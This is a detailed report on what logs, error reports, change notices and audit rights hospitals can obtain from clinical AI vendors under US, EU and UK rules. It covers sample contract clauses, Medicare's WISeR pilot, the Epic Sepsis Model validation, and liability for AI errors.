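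For medical devices, the duty to report incidents under Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already covers injuries and deaths. If an image-reading tool misses a tumour, the manufacturer would normally report it under the device rules described earlier.

Article 53 of the Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models, to give documentation to the vendors that build on them. It includes details such as the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the type of data used to train it, but not logs of individual calls. Providers of some open-source models are exempt. A hospital that wants to see the documentation has to ask the vendor for it.

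### When the European duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

| What is covered | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation from upstream providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already applies |
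| High-risk uses on the Act's separate list, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an independent assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both of the last two rows. A hospital should ask the vendor which date it is working towards.

The Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly, so many older tools may stay outside it for longer. An image reader that a hospital bought in 2027 might never have to meet the logging duty if its design never changes much. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, have a separate final deadline in August 2030.

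The duties for medical devices could also change before they begin. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, as part of a revision of the device rules. The Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logs, would then no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the change takes effect, so a hospital that signs a five-year contract now should not count on the Act for access to logs in 2028.

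### What European hospitals can ask for now

Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers must supply instructions for use, monitor their devices after sale and warn users when they act on a safety problem. The Regulation doesn't require a record of each run, but its rules on identifiers help hospitals tell versions apart. Software needs a new device identifier when a change, such as a new or modified algorithm, alters its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes, require only a new production identifier. A hospital that records both identifiers can check whether a rise in alarms began with an update, but they don't guarantee advance notice of one.

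Data protection law gives the hospital a more direct right to information from the vendor. When a vendor processes patients' data on a hospital's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that binds the vendor to the hospital's documented instructions. The contract must also let the hospital, or an auditor it appoints, inspect how the vendor meets its data protection duties. A hospital can use this right to find out where an AI scribe's recordings go, who can open them and when the vendor deletes them. It can also instruct the vendor to return patients' data when the contract ends.

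This audit right does not extend to testing whether the tool works. An auditor could confirm that the vendor stores every prompt securely and still have no authority to run 300 old scans through the model. The right is also weaker if the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, such as developing products, because the vendor then acts as a separate controller with its own responsibilities. The hospital should establish the vendor's role for each use of the data before signing the contract.

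### Clinical safety rules in the UK

In England, two NHS standards cover health IT systems, including software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and identify how the system could harm patients. Both standards have been in their present form since 2018.

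The manufacturer records these dangers in a hazard log and explains in a clinical safety case report why the remaining risks are acceptable. It has to make the report available to the health organisation, which needs it for its own assessment. For an AI scribe, the hazard log might list "draft omits an allergy", with a clinician's review of the draft as the safeguard.

Despite its name, a hazard log is documentation and does not record events as they happen. The hospital could not learn from the entry about allergies how often clinicians catch omissions. If the hospital's own checks of notes show that this safeguard works poorly, the hospital and the vendor both have a reason to revise the hazard log.

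DCB0129 also requires the manufacturer to collect and review reported safety problems, record incidents and how it resolved them, and reassess the risks when it modifies the system. A hospital can ask for the updated safety case before it accepts a new version. But the manufacturer's duty to reassess the risks depends on its knowing about the change. If an upstream provider alters a language model without telling the manufacturer, the safety case may go out of date.

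British device law adds duties for tools that qualify as medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older European rules, which put much standalone software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers can usually declare products in that class compliant themselves, without the independent assessment that the EU now requires for most diagnostic software. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale, including warning users about safety problems.

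UK law has no equivalent of the AI Act's logging duty. It does keep the GDPR's rules on vendors that process data for a hospital, so British hospitals have the same limited right to audit. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The European duties may still help hospitals elsewhere. If the Act's current timetable holds, a vendor that sells the same product in all three markets will have to build a logging function for the EU. A British or American hospital can reasonably ask for the same function, and the vendor would struggle to argue that logging is technically impossible.

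### The three jurisdictions compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with later dates where a rule is about to begin or end.

| What the vendor supplies | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | No general duty to log each AI run. Certified record software logs access to charts | High-risk devices must log events from 2 August 2028. Hospitals have no express right to the vendor's copy | No specific duty to log each AI run |
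| Error reports | Device manufacturers report serious events to the FDA but need not send hospitals their findings | Device manufacturers report serious incidents to regulators and warn users about safety action | Similar device duties. In England, suppliers of other health IT must also record and resolve safety incidents |
| Notice of changes | No general right to advance notice | No general right to advance notice. Major software changes need a new device identifier | No general right to advance notice. In England, suppliers must reassess safety when they modify a system |
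| Documentation | Device labelling. Exempt decision support must let clinicians review its basis. Source attributes end on 28 December 2026 | Device instructions now, with fuller instructions for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 | Device instructions. In England, a clinical safety case report for health IT |
| Audit access | The FDA can inspect device manufacturers. Hospitals have no general right to audit a tool | Hospitals can audit how a vendor processes data for them, but not the tool's accuracy | The same limited right to audit data processing |

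## What audit access should the contract secure?

The law gives hospitals no general right to a vendor's logs or to test how well its tool works, so they have to secure these rights by contract. Audit access can range from reading a document to examining the model's code. Most hospitals will learn the most from access between these extremes, through regular exports of the event log and a place to test the tool on their own cases.

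### Levels of access and the errors they expose

Documents such as the model card, instructions for use and validation report can show that a tool doesn't suit the hospital's planned use. If the developer tested a deterioration score only on adults, a children's ward should not use it. Documents can also reveal a design fault before it harms anyone, such as a tool that predicts the cost of care when the hospital wants to predict patients' need for it. But they can't show what the tool did for any particular patient, and the hospital has to trust that they are accurate.

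Exported event logs show what happened to the hospital's own patients. Once staff add outcomes, they can use the logs to see how often the tool fails and under what conditions. The logs seldom prove the cause, as with the ageing blood tests in Bern. They also don't cover versions that the hospital has not yet used. Because the vendor's software writes the logs, the hospital still needs its own count of patients to spot gaps in them.

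A test environment is a separate copy of the tool, on which the hospital can run cases without affecting care. Analysts can use it to establish causes. For example, they could run 300 stored cases twice, once with the blood test at its true age and once as if it were fresh, and see how much the score changes. They could also try a new version on several years of patients from a small group, such as people on beta blockers. The copy won't reveal faults in the live data feed, which show up only in silent mode or in live use. It may also have a different threshold or upstream model from the live tool, so analysts should first run some logged cases through it and check that the results match.

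The vendor's internal test results and investigation files can reveal errors that the vendor already knows about. A hospital might learn that two other customers reported late alarms last year, or that the vendor tried ten versions and released the one with the best score on the test cases. The files can't expose a fault that nobody looked for. They also give the vendor's view of each cause, and the vendor may be too quick to blame users.

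Access to the model itself covers its code, its parameters and perhaps its training data. In a fairly simple risk score, an expert might find that the code treats a missing result as normal. A large language model's parameters seldom explain why it left an allergy out of a particular note, and the vendor may not have them if another company runs the model. An expert also can't learn from the model whether doctors ignore its alarms. Few hospitals have staff who could do this work, so it makes most sense for an independent assessor to examine the model after serious harm that logs and tests cannot explain. The assessor would still need the log, because the model doesn't contain a record of what it showed a nurse at a particular time.

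### Vendors' objections and how to answer them

Vendors reasonably fear that audit access will reveal trade secrets, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's questionnaire for buyers includes a question about how vendors prevent theft and reverse engineering of their models. The risk depends on the level of access. It is small for the log, most of which the hospital has already seen, and for tests. Running 300 cases twice takes 600 runs, fewer than the 720 that a tool scoring each patient hourly makes in a day on a full 30-bed ward. The test would therefore give an imitator little that routine use does not.

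Vendors have a stronger case for keeping internal files and the model secret, but they can still show them under controlled conditions. Reviewers can read the material in a secure room, on a computer that has no internet connection and doesn't allow copying. The vendor may check their notes for trade secrets but should not be able to delete a finding about safety. Alternatively, an independent assessor can see everything and tell the hospital only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the model takes into account how old a blood test is. The hospital should help choose the assessor, because one the vendor selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

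Audit access can also weaken security, since every new account or connection gives attackers another way in. A vendor can avoid much of this risk by sending the log to the hospital, so that hospital staff never log in to the live system. It can also keep the test environment separate from the live tool.

To protect other customers' data, the vendor can filter the event log by customer and remove patient and hospital names from investigation files. It can keep the version, the conditions that triggered the fault and the number of sites affected. If the tool has only two or three customers, even these details could identify a hospital, so the vendor should ask that hospital for consent.

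Audits also cost money. The Council's guide acknowledges that a duplicate test system takes hardware and staff, and leaves each organisation to decide based on its view of the risk. A contract can limit routine audits to one a year, with more after a serious incident. Customers can also share an assessment. If 60 hospitals share one that costs $60,000 (an invented figure), each pays $1,000.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer, because an honest account of a fault can help a patient's lawyers. The hospital and the vendor can agree that sharing the cause of an error is not an admission of fault, as US device rules provide for incident reports, but a court can still order them to hand over evidence. Most AI vendors already disclaim any warranty that their outputs are accurate, according to the *Essential Checklist* published in 2025 by the US law firm Epstein Becker Green.

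Good records can also protect a vendor. Morgan Lewis recommends dividing liability by cause, with separate provisions for design defects, faulty connections to the health record, poor data from the hospital, and use outside the tool's purpose. Under such a contract, the two sides need logs to establish what caused a failure, and a log showing that the hospital's laboratory feed was late could clear the vendor.

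### What the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract secures

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide of April 2026 offers sample wording for 17 contract clauses, along with terms for the privacy agreements that US law requires when a vendor handles patients' data. Its strong terms on changes require the vendor to send detailed release notes at least 30 days before an update and to install it in the hospital's test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the vendor must help it return to the previous version if the new one performs worse.

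A right to reject updates may be hard to use with a cloud service that runs one version for all customers, or after an upstream provider retires the old model. The contract should therefore state how long the old version will stay available. According to the guide, major updates also often reset a customer's settings to the vendor's defaults. For a deterioration score, that could include the alarm threshold, so staff need to check the settings after every update.

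The sample contract also covers error reports well. The vendor must immediately notify the hospital and regulators of deaths, serious injuries and "near-harm events" that may be associated with the tool. It must report model failures and unusual performance within 2 hours if they are critical and within 24 hours otherwise, then investigate the root cause. The wording arguably covers events at other hospitals, since it isn't limited to the hospital's own patients, but a vendor could read it more narrowly. Adding "at any customer's site" would remove the ambiguity.

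The contract is weaker on event logs. Its security clause lists "comprehensive audit logging" alongside encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a vendor could satisfy that with a record of who logged in. The privacy terms go further, requiring logs of all the AI system's processing of patient data and giving the hospital access to system logs for privacy audits. They also require help with patients' requests, including audit trails of AI decisions where technically feasible. The incident clause requires system logs after a failure.

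All these rights apply only on particular occasions, such as a privacy audit, a patient's request or a known incident. None gives the hospital a regular export of routine runs, which it needs to calculate an error rate and to discover many incidents. The Council's questionnaire asks whether logs exist for all AI outputs, how long the vendor keeps them and whether customers can get them. A hospital should attach the answers to the contract, because otherwise the vendor may not be bound by them.

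Some of the other clauses could get in the way of error analysis:

- **Confidentiality.** Performance benchmarks are confidential, for a suggested five years after the contract ends. The hospital could argue that error rates it measured are its own information, but the vendor could call them its benchmarks. The contract protects each party's "obligation" to report safety events to regulators. That doesn't clearly cover a voluntary report to ECRI, or a warning to another hospital, about a near miss that nobody has a duty to report.
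- **Use of data.** The vendor may not use the hospital's data to train, validate or improve any model without written consent, although another clause requires it to revalidate the model after a reported clinical problem. The contract itself should give consent to keep confirmed errors as test cases.
- **Audits.** The hospital can inspect the vendor's systems and data handling on 30 days' notice, but has no express right to run test cases except before an update. If a scribe deletes its recordings after 14 days, they will be gone before the inspection begins. The licence also bans attempts to extract the model, and a vendor could stretch that ban to cover repeated tests with altered inputs.
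- **Termination.** The vendor must return the hospital's data within 30 days and destroy its own copies, including logs. The guide's checklist for ending a contract lists audit trails and records of overrides among the data to identify, so the Council clearly expects hospitals to consider them. But the sample definition of customer data names inputs, outputs and feedback and leaves out versions, thresholds and run times. A vendor could return the outputs and delete the only record of which version produced them.

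The sample contract's performance guarantees are also too weak. It promises a minimum accuracy, which even a deterioration score that never raised an alarm could achieve. Epstein Becker Green recommends replacing broad guarantees of accuracy with specific measures. For a deterioration score, these could be sensitivity and positive predictive value at an agreed threshold. The sample contract gives the hospital a discount for excessive downtime but specifies no similar compensation for poor accuracy.

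Another clause requires the vendor to report a fall in performance within 48 hours. Detecting a fall in sensitivity requires the hospital to send patient outcomes to the vendor or calculate sensitivity itself.

The Council's cybersecurity working group wrote the guide, which probably explains why it is more thorough on security and privacy than on measuring errors. Its wording is still a good base, because a few sentences can close each gap.

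### How the Health AI Partnership's framework compares

The Health AI Partnership, a collaborative coordinated from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, approaches the problem from the buyer's side. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes a free tool that the group published in the journal *NEJM AI*. It lists what vendors should disclose in five areas:

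- what the system can do and what it is for
- its performance, possible biases, risks and regulatory status
- how the vendor protects, reuses and retains data
- what the hospital needs to install it, and the total cost
- who supports, monitors and maintains it after launch

The framework is broader than a model card. Mark Sendak, who helped develop it, wrote on LinkedIn that model cards suit clinicians who need a short summary, but that people who buy and install a tool need far more detail. Sendak co-founded Vega Health, which is building a marketplace for proven healthcare AI, so he has a commercial interest in careful assessment, but his argument is consistent with what the documents can and can't show.

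The framework helps a hospital choose between vendors, and the Council's clauses help it hold the chosen vendor to its promises, but the hospital still needs to specify which logs it wants. The framework covers data retention and monitoring, as Healthcare Innovation reports, but has no separate area for event logs or error reports. A buyer who uses it should ask to see a sample export from a real customer, with patients' details removed, before signing.

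### What Medicare's inspection rights revealed

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, is a rare example of a powerful buyer checking AI vendors. The tool in its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot is administrative rather than clinical, and helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. Since January 2026, providers in six states have had to seek advance approval for 13 kinds of service or face a review before Medicare pays. Six companies use AI to help review the requests.

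The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, wrote oversight procedures and grounds for action into its agreements with the companies. The public knows this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the records in March. The records EFF lists include the agreements, a guide to audits and quality measures, and CMS's letters to four of the companies. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of the latest 800 or so pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Hanson's *Newsweek* article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, gives the details of the letters.

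| Date (2026) | Company | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for a first decision was three days |
| 20 February | Innovaccer (Ohio) | The online portal was still not working after an extension to 5 February |
| 27 February | Zyter (Arizona) | The company had not sent any decision letters to providers or patients |
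| 17 March | Virtix Health (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of denials raised questions |

CMS could act on this evidence. It demanded a correction plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

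Most of these problems concern delays and paperwork, which a buyer can detect from dates, counts and complaints. Only the letter to Virtix questioned the decisions themselves. In the records released in September, EFF found that two companies had denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix had denied more than it approved. These numbers justify an investigation, but CMS can't tell from them how many denials were wrong. To find out, it would need independent clinicians to judge a random sample of requests, including approved ones.

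The meaning of an approval also depends on how the company reached it. According to EFF, about a month before the launch Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Approvals from such a period are no evidence of the software's accuracy, but an analyst who had only the totals could mistake them for the tool's judgements.

CMS's main safeguard is that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF questions whether they have enough time and authority to overrule the software. An event log could help answer this if it recorded the tool's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the time between them. EFF also asked for any tests of the tools for accuracy, bias or invented content. EFF lists no such tests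 among the released records, though the companies' applications may describe some, and CMS was still handing over documents in September.

The pilot also shows that a buyer's rights have little effect if poor results barely reduce the vendor's pay. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves on denials, except where a patient wins an appeal. Under the guide that EFF obtained, poor quality scores lower their pay by only 5–10%. A company could offset even a 10% cut if extra denials raised the savings by about 11% and patients did not overturn them.

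The letters cover only the first three months of a pilot due to run until the end of 2031, and Hanson notes that they don't establish whether patients lost necessary care. There are signs of harm from delay. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Members of Congress have asked CMS for basic figures on decision times, denials and appeals, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals and patients did not get the results through the buyer's right to inspect, so a contract also has to say what the buyer may publish.

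### The terms to ask for

The table lists terms that would close the gaps in the sample contract. The log should contain the nine fields described earlier. Any period in the table that is not in the Council's guide is a suggested starting point for negotiation.

| Term | What the contract should require | Minimum for a small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Log fields and export format | A record of every run, including failures and runs without an alarm, with all agreed fields. Monthly export in an open format, with an explanation of each field | Time, version, patient and output for every run, in a file that opens as a spreadsheet |
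| Retention | A period for each tool, based on how long its errors can take to appear. A complaint or audit request stops deletion at once | The vendor stops deletion when the clinic emails a complaint |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of serious harm or a dangerous near miss at any customer's site, followed by the cause, versions affected and correction | A copy of every safety warning the vendor sends to other customers |
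| Change notice | 30 days' notice of new versions, thresholds and upstream models, or 72 hours for urgent security fixes. A list of any settings the update resets | The same notice by email |
| Testing rights | Permission to run the hospital's own cases at any time, including with altered inputs. Access to test results and investigation files under confidentiality terms | Results from an independent test on similar patients |
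| Freedom to report and publish | Freedom to tell regulators, ECRI, patients and other hospitals about errors, and to publish error rates. The vendor may comment but not veto | Freedom to report any error to anyone who needs to know for safety |
| Duties passed to upstream providers | Exact model versions, notice of changes and help with investigations, as well as privacy terms | The name of the upstream model, and notice when it changes |
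| Handover at exit | All logs and an explanation of their fields, a list of unresolved faults, and no deletion until the hospital confirms that it can read the export | 30 days to download everything after the contract ends |

A vendor can promise only what its upstream provider has agreed to supply. The Council's privacy terms require the vendor to pass on restrictions on patient data, but they don't require the provider to label its versions or preserve evidence of errors. The hospital should ask to see the relevant part of the vendor's agreement with the provider, with prices removed. If the provider won't give notice of changes, the vendor can run a fixed set of test cases every day and warn its customers when the answers change.

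Morgan Lewis advises keeping access to the old tool during the move to a new one. That access also lets the hospital run both tools on the same patients and compare their errors. The Council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor withdraws a product, which leaves time for the comparison.

Small clinics can rarely negotiate all this, and would not have the staff to use it. The Council suggests that small and rural organisations start with a baseline set of questions and controls. The minimum terms in the table require little extra work from the vendor, because they mostly cover information it already has or prepares for larger customers. A clinic can ask for the terms the vendor has given a nearby hospital, or buy through a network that negotiates for all its members.

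Audits also reveal more when a network of clinics combines the results. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 2% of notes. A clinic that checks 25 notes a month will find no such error in about three months out of five, and can't tell whether an update helped. If 40 clinics each check 25 notes, together they will find about 20 errors a month.

Clinics don't need the vendor's permission to save the scribe's drafts before doctors edit them or to record the date of every visible change. They should also check the contract's termination terms. The Council's sample contract suggests letting either side end the agreement on 90 days' notice, which may be more useful to a small clinic than the right to an audit it could not afford.

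## What happens when a vendor withholds the information?

Without the vendor's records, a health organisation will still hear about some errors, because clinicians and patients notice them. But depending on which records are missing, it may be unable to tell how many errors the tool makes, whether an update helped, or why a particular error happened.

### What each missing item costs

In the worked example, a tool flagged 1,000 of 10,000 hospital stays and caught 200 of the 500 patients who became critically ill. Suppose the vendor omits one item at a time from the log.

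If the log omits unflagged cases, the hospital can still calculate that 20% of the flags were correct, but it can't calculate the sensitivity unless its own records identify everyone who became critically ill. Even with those records, it would know that the tool missed 300 patients but not whether their scores were close to zero or just below the threshold, where a lower threshold would have caught them.

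If the log omits the model's version, the hospital can't tell whether the tool is improving. Suppose the vendor replaced the model halfway through the year. The old version caught 75 of the 250 patients who became critically ill in the first half, and the new one caught 125 of 250 in the second. The hospital would report a sensitivity of 40% for the year, which is wrong for both versions (30% and 50%). Even if analysts noticed the rise, they couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the later patients were easier to predict.

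The inputs help to explain individual errors. When reviewers ranked the causes of 40 missed cases, an old blood test had lowered the score in 16. At that rate, old tests would have lowered the scores of about 120 of the 300 missed patients. Without the inputs, the hospital would know only that the score was low, because the chart shows which blood tests existed at the time but not which one the tool used.

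Without timestamps, the hospital can't tell whether an alarm came early enough to help. If 60 of the 200 correct alarms sounded after a nurse had called for help, only 140 of the 500 patients benefited from a warning, and sensitivity counting only those warnings would be 28% instead of 40%. The tool also missed 300 patients, about 60 of them because a result arrived after it had run, and the hospital couldn't identify which ones.

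### What the organisation can recover alone

A hospital can estimate the number of missed patients without the vendor's help. In the example, experts found 10 missed patients in a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged stays, which suggests that the tool missed 300 in all. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, shows how far chance could have shifted this result:

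(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 10/300, *n* is 300, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 1.82% to 6.03%, or 164 to 542 missed patients. The sensitivity is therefore between 200 / (200 + 542) = 27% and 200 / (200 + 164) = 55%.

This range is too wide to show whether an update helped, but reviewers can use it to refute a vendor's claim. If the tool had 85% sensitivity, it would have missed only about 35 patients, and the reviewers would expect to find about one of them in their sample. The chance of finding ten would be less than one in a million. At 15 minutes per chart, the review takes 75 hours.

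The hospital can detect some unannounced changes by giving the tool the same invented cases every week. For an AI scribe, staff could play a recorded mock consultation every Monday, repeating it ten times because a language model's drafts vary even when nothing has changed. If most drafts omit an allergy that they used to include, somebody has probably altered the software. The hospital can't tell from this whether the vendor or an upstream provider made the change.

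Times and inputs are harder to recover. The hospital's paging system may show when an alarm reached a nurse's phone, and the electronic health record's history may show what the chart contained at that moment. But the tool may have fetched its data minutes earlier or converted a value wrongly, so a reconstruction from the chart is only approximate.

### Logging at a gateway

A hospital can also make its own log with a gateway, a server under its control that passes messages between its systems and the tool. When the hospital sends a chest X-ray to an AI tool that reads images, the gateway records the time, the patient and the image's number, then forwards the image. When the result comes back, the gateway records the result and the time. If no result arrives, the hospital has a record of that too. The same method works for a risk score that an outside company computes from data the hospital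 sends, and for a language model that the hospital's own software calls.

The gateway can use the same kind of storage as MedLog. In Noori and colleagues' design, programs send their messages to a central collector through a write-only connection, so they can add records but cannot read the patient data already there.

A gateway records what enters and leaves the vendor's system, but not what happens inside it, such as the instructions the vendor adds to a prompt or any calls to an upstream provider. It records the model's version only if the tool returns it with each answer. The log can still settle some disputes. For example, if it shows that the hospital sent a weight of 80 kg and the tool recommended a dose for a patient of 176 kg, the error arose on the vendor's side.

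This method doesn't work for features that run inside the vendor's own system. A deterioration score built into the electronic health record reads the patient's data and writes its result within the record supplier's software, so nothing passes through the gateway. This is a serious limitation, because most US hospitals that use AI have tools from their record supplier. An AI scribe on a doctor's phone may also send audio straight to the vendor. In both cases, the hospital can log only what the software lets it extract, as Mount Sinai did with an Epic model's predictions of missed appointments.

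A gateway also has drawbacks. It stores another copy of sensitive data, and if it breaks down, the tool may stop working. The hospital can design the gateway to keep forwarding messages when logging fails, but the log will then have gaps, which staff should mark.

### Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from data in the patient's record. Epic built it into its record software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it with little published evidence from outside the company. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model on their own patients.

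*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores from before sepsis began with whether the patient met clinical criteria for it. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Some counts are calculated from the reported figures.

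| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The model also added little to what doctors already noticed. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

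Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do before launch. It also said the threshold was low, suitable for a team that wants "to cast a wide net", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The low threshold can't explain the main results, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and a higher one would have missed even more patients.

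The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which better explains part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that sees a vendor's AUROC without the definition behind it can't tell what the figure measures.

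Epic said that its customers' administrators could see the model's formula and inputs, but a formula doesn't show how well a model works on a particular hospital's patients. Michigan could find this out because it had scores both for patients who crossed the threshold and for those who never did.

Later studies showed how much the Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

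Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's data and uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. These changes address the main criticisms, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the Michigan study caused them.

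The new version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Results still varied widely between sites, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and silence some alerts. In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that local testing and customisation were consistent with the company's guidance.

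Other health organisations have made similar comparisons. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared a vendor's reported performance with results from two children's emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2024. This kind of comparison requires stored scores and outcomes, but not the model's code.

### Who bears the consequences

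Missing records put patients at more risk than anyone else, because a fault that nobody can explain will probably happen again. A patient the tool has already harmed may also be unable to prove it. In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. If a deterioration score gave no warning, both sides will want to know what the screen showed and when.

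Doctors need this evidence too. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, whether or not the AI recommended it. A doctor who departed from the standard on the tool's advice would therefore be in a weak legal position, and a weaker one if nobody could establish what the tool had advised.

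Doctors sign the notes that AI scribes write. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians remain responsible for any errors in those notes. No malpractice case over an AI scribe had become public by September 2026. Many malpractice claims settle privately, however, and Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that the lack of public cases doesn't mean there are none.

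Patients can also sue the health organisation, for example over how it chose or supervised the tool. The organisation may then be unable to explain the failure, because developers often hold the necessary logs and performance data, according to Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green.

The vendor may escape liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are coming to hold the companies behind an AI system, from its design and training to its deployment, responsible for what it does. Given the Alabama ruling, neither vendors nor patients can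 be sure that a court will reach that conclusion.

Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* that patients who sue a developer over a defective design often also have to show that a safer design was possible, which is hard for AI. Logged inputs could help them show this. If the score rises above the threshold when an expert reruns the tool without the old blood test, a version that ignores old tests would have raised the alarm.

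### The doctors' proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move more of the liability away from doctors. Its issue brief of 29 October 2026 assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the brief's main argument that doctors can't be expected to protect patients from a tool when they don't control how others develop and deploy it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to pay the other's legal costs and damages.

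In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data. If an organisation requires staff to use a product that then causes harm, the AMA wants the organisation to be responsible.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this division of liability, but its argument about evidence is good. One of its examples is a tool that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor has no way to check. Logs would still be needed under a liability shield, because proving that a doctor used the tool as intended would require showing what it displayed and what the doctor did next.

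Vendors and hospitals disagree about who should do the monitoring. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for it, Bettelheim reports. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care* describes an earlier AMA policy under which intellectual property deserves protection but must not override patients' right to transparency.

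### What a lawsuit can and can't recover

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery may force a vendor to hand over logs it refused to give the hospital. A court can also order a company that isn't being sued to produce documents. But a patient might not sue until a year or more after the event, and a court can't recover records that the vendor has already deleted.

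Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. A vendor that deleted records on its normal schedule before that point has usually broken no rule. The hospital should therefore write to the vendor within days of a serious incident and tell it to keep the records. A vendor that isn't a party to the dispute may not have to comply unless its contract requires it to.

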